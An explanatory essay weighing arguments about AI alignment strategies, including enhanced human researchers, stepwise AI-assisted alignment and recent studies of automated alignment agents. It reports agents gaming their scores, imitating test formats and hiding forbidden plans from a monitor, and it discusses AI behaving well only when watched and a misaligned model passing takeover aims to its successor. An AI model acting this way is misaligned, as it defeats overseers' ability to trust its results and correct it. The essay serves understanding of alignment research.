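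On the first premise, the supplement's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* points out that direct attempts to solve the problem usually involve understanding much more about intelligence, and that scientists have made little progress on this in seventy years. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still thinking within MIRI's own framework. The slow progress doesn't settle the matter, because people may not need a theory of intelligence. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, although many boilers exploded. A review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment as one of three questions the book leaves open.

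The second premise is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose one proposed solution in 100 would work, and a researcher feels confident about 90 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, she feels confident about 90 good ones and 1,980 bad ones, so her confidence is justified only about 4 per cent of the time. If she felt confident about only one bad proposal in 1,000, her confidence would be justified about 90 per cent of the time, even though her ideas would be no better. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for this kind of improvement. They expect enhanced researchers to keep making mistakes, but to notice when they are rationalising and to stop being systematically overconfident.

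Their main example of poor judgement is alchemy. Nuclear physics makes it possible to turn lead into gold, and knowing how to do it should feel different from only seeming to know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realising that mercury is poisoning them.

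The example shows that a whole community of capable people can be wrong for centuries, but it is weaker evidence that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Isaac Newton was one of the most intelligent people in history, and he spent decades on alchemy. Chemists who were no more intelligent than Newton corrected the alchemists' mistakes, mainly by weighing things carefully, publishing their methods and repeating one another's experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that those habits took generations of failure to develop, and that the failures were survivable. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the third premise.

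Einstein is their example of what exceptional minds can do. He arrived at general relativity from a few early hints, long before satellite clocks would have made physicists adopt it. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines physicists reaching the theory without him, adding one unexplained correction after another to Newton's theory until somebody found the simple equations behind them. On this account, Einstein's intelligence saved decades of observation, which matters a great deal if observations are dangerous.

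But Einstein's judgement of his own work was less reliable. He took about eight years to reach the theory. In 1913 he published a version with the wrong equations and defended it for two years. It gave the wrong figure for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier, whereas the final version gave the right one. In 1936 he submitted a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist, and a referee found the mistake. Einstein could find a deep theory with little evidence, but he still needed measurements and other people's checks to discover his mistakes. People more intelligent than Einstein might not need these, but his career does not show that.

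### Is there really no second try?

The third premise can mean two things. One is that people will at some point run their first system that could kill everyone, and that they won't be able to try again if it is badly misaligned. This is hard to dispute if such systems are possible. The other, stronger claim is that what people learn from weaker systems will be of little use then. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because he expected researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

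Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide information, but he thinks some problems will appear only in powerful ones, such as a system that behaves well because it has worked out that people are watching. *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* includes the reply that safe and dangerous conditions may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The comparison also shows how transfer can fail, since a hairdryer made for America's 120 volts will overheat on Australia's 230. People who understand electricity can predict which American machines will work in Australia, but nobody yet has a comparable list of the differences that matter between a weak AI system and a very powerful one.

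*Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that warnings are useless to people who don't know how to respond. Its example is OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic and imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. But experts outside the company had warned about its approach in 2018, so the case is better evidence that people ignore warnings they could understand, a fault that more intelligence might not correct.

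Estimates of the risk also depend on how far one accepts the three premises. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI systems might take over, but rejects Yudkowsky's view that the probability is more than 98 per cent.

### More researchers or more intelligent ones

A group with good tools can often solve a problem that no individual can, as Hales's team did when it checked the proof of the Kepler conjecture with proof assistants. AI alignment has never had an effort on the scale of the largest scientific projects. In an online discussion, one researcher guessed that total spending on technical and policy work over 20 years was less than one year's budget at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which is about €1.2 billion.

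Another participant doubted that adding researchers would help much. He thought the number of people working on alignment had grown roughly a hundredfold, but that most of the resulting research avoided the central problem. Even with 100 years to build up the field, he gave himself perhaps a 25 per cent chance of success. These are personal guesses, but the argument for adding researchers does have a real weakness. If nobody can tell good work from bad, more researchers will produce more of both, so adding them helps most when somebody can check the results.

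### How soon could people become more intelligent?

Yudkowsky and Soares are not experts in enhancement. The only support they give for its feasibility is that several biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

One possible method is to select embryos by their genes. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and his colleagues estimated that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better genetic predictors would increase the gain, but it would have to be many times larger to produce anyone more intelligent than Einstein. Any method that works on embryos is also slow, because a child conceived in 2027 will not turn 25 until the early 2050s and would then need time to do the research. A method for adults would avoid that delay, but ordinary training mostly improves the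 skill that people practise, as with the student whose memory improved for digits but not for letters.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would have better reason to trust the motives of enhanced researchers than those of an AI, because the researchers would have much the same brains and emotions as everybody else. They admit that such a group might try to seize power, and they would want its members to be visibly altruistic, to gain intelligence slowly and to work in a well-designed institution. Researchers with good motives could still make mistakes, and everyone else would have to decide whether to believe their solution. People could first test the group's judgement on hard problems whose answers later become known. Even these researchers would be far less intelligent than a superintelligence, and if Conitzer's comparison with ants is right, it might have options that they could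 not imagine either.

### Letting each AI system help with the next

Using AI for the research would be much faster. Under this plan, people align a moderately capable system and then use it to help align a slightly more capable successor, which helps align the next one. People never have to oversee a system far more capable than they are without help. One defender compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which the first case is true and each case establishes the next.

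Christiano made a similar argument with an analogy to breeding. He thought people would probably succeed at breeding other people to be friendly and willing to accept correction across the present range of human ability. He expected the process to keep working until far beyond that range if the most intelligent of the friendly people kept running it carefully.

The comparison with induction depends on how reliable each step is. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, 20 steps would all succeed about 82 per cent of the time; at 90 per cent a step, they would do so about 12 per cent of the time. People can improve these odds if they notice a bad step and redo it. The most serious danger is a bad step that nobody notices. A researcher at Anthropic who regards the plan as the main hope worries that a misaligned model could train its successor to share its aims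 and leave any takeover to that more capable system.

The plan also needs AI systems to be useful for research well before they become too dangerous to use. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that this interval could be very short, because Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. Chess programs, however, took about 30 years to go from first beating amateurs in tournaments to defeating the world champion, and AI progress in research may resemble either game.

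In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI system able to solve the alignment problem would have to be intelligent enough to be strategic and deceptive, and that people could not tell its correct proposals from its mistakes or traps. Asking it to try again doesn't help, because it can keep revising until the reviewers find nothing wrong. For example, a reviewer who wrongly approves 5 per cent of bad proposals will more likely than not have approved at least one by the fourteenth. Debate between AI systems is one attempt to make such proposals easier to judge, but it has not yet consistently helped judges who lack the relevant ability.

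Alignment research done by AI systems could go wrong even if the systems aren't hostile. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues set aside sabotage and the case in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution. Much alignment research involves tasks with no clear standard of success, and they argue that AI systems could make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Everyone would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe.

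### What automated researchers have achieved

Some alignment research is easy to check, and AI systems are already good at it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then ran a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already had tests for. These included deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

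For each kind of behaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small, openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to use a stronger model's answers as training data or to look at the test questions. A method also failed if it significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

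The agents' score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed. For example, raising a model from 40 to 85 points out of 100 closes 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75 per cent. Each kind of behaviour had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by neglecting one test.

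The AI agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the bad behaviour when another AI system questioned the model over several turns. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. The theory of proxy goals predicts this, because one test leaves out more of what people want than several different ones do.

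The comparison with human researchers is less informative. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the best method is. In Anthropic's summary, the agents score 85 per cent on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people should choose the tests and refine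 the promising methods while agents do the searching.

In the part of the study closest to stepwise delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the result is weak evidence about supervising a much stronger system.

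The whole study relied on existing tests. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to measure, and that failures that emerge only over days of work would be much slower to study. They did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, drops the qualifier "well-characterized" from the paper's title. The paper's title is more accurate, and its qualifier excludes the research that worries Bowkis and his colleagues, for which nobody has a reliable test.

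A monitoring system, itself based on Opus 4.8, also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a test's format in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself.
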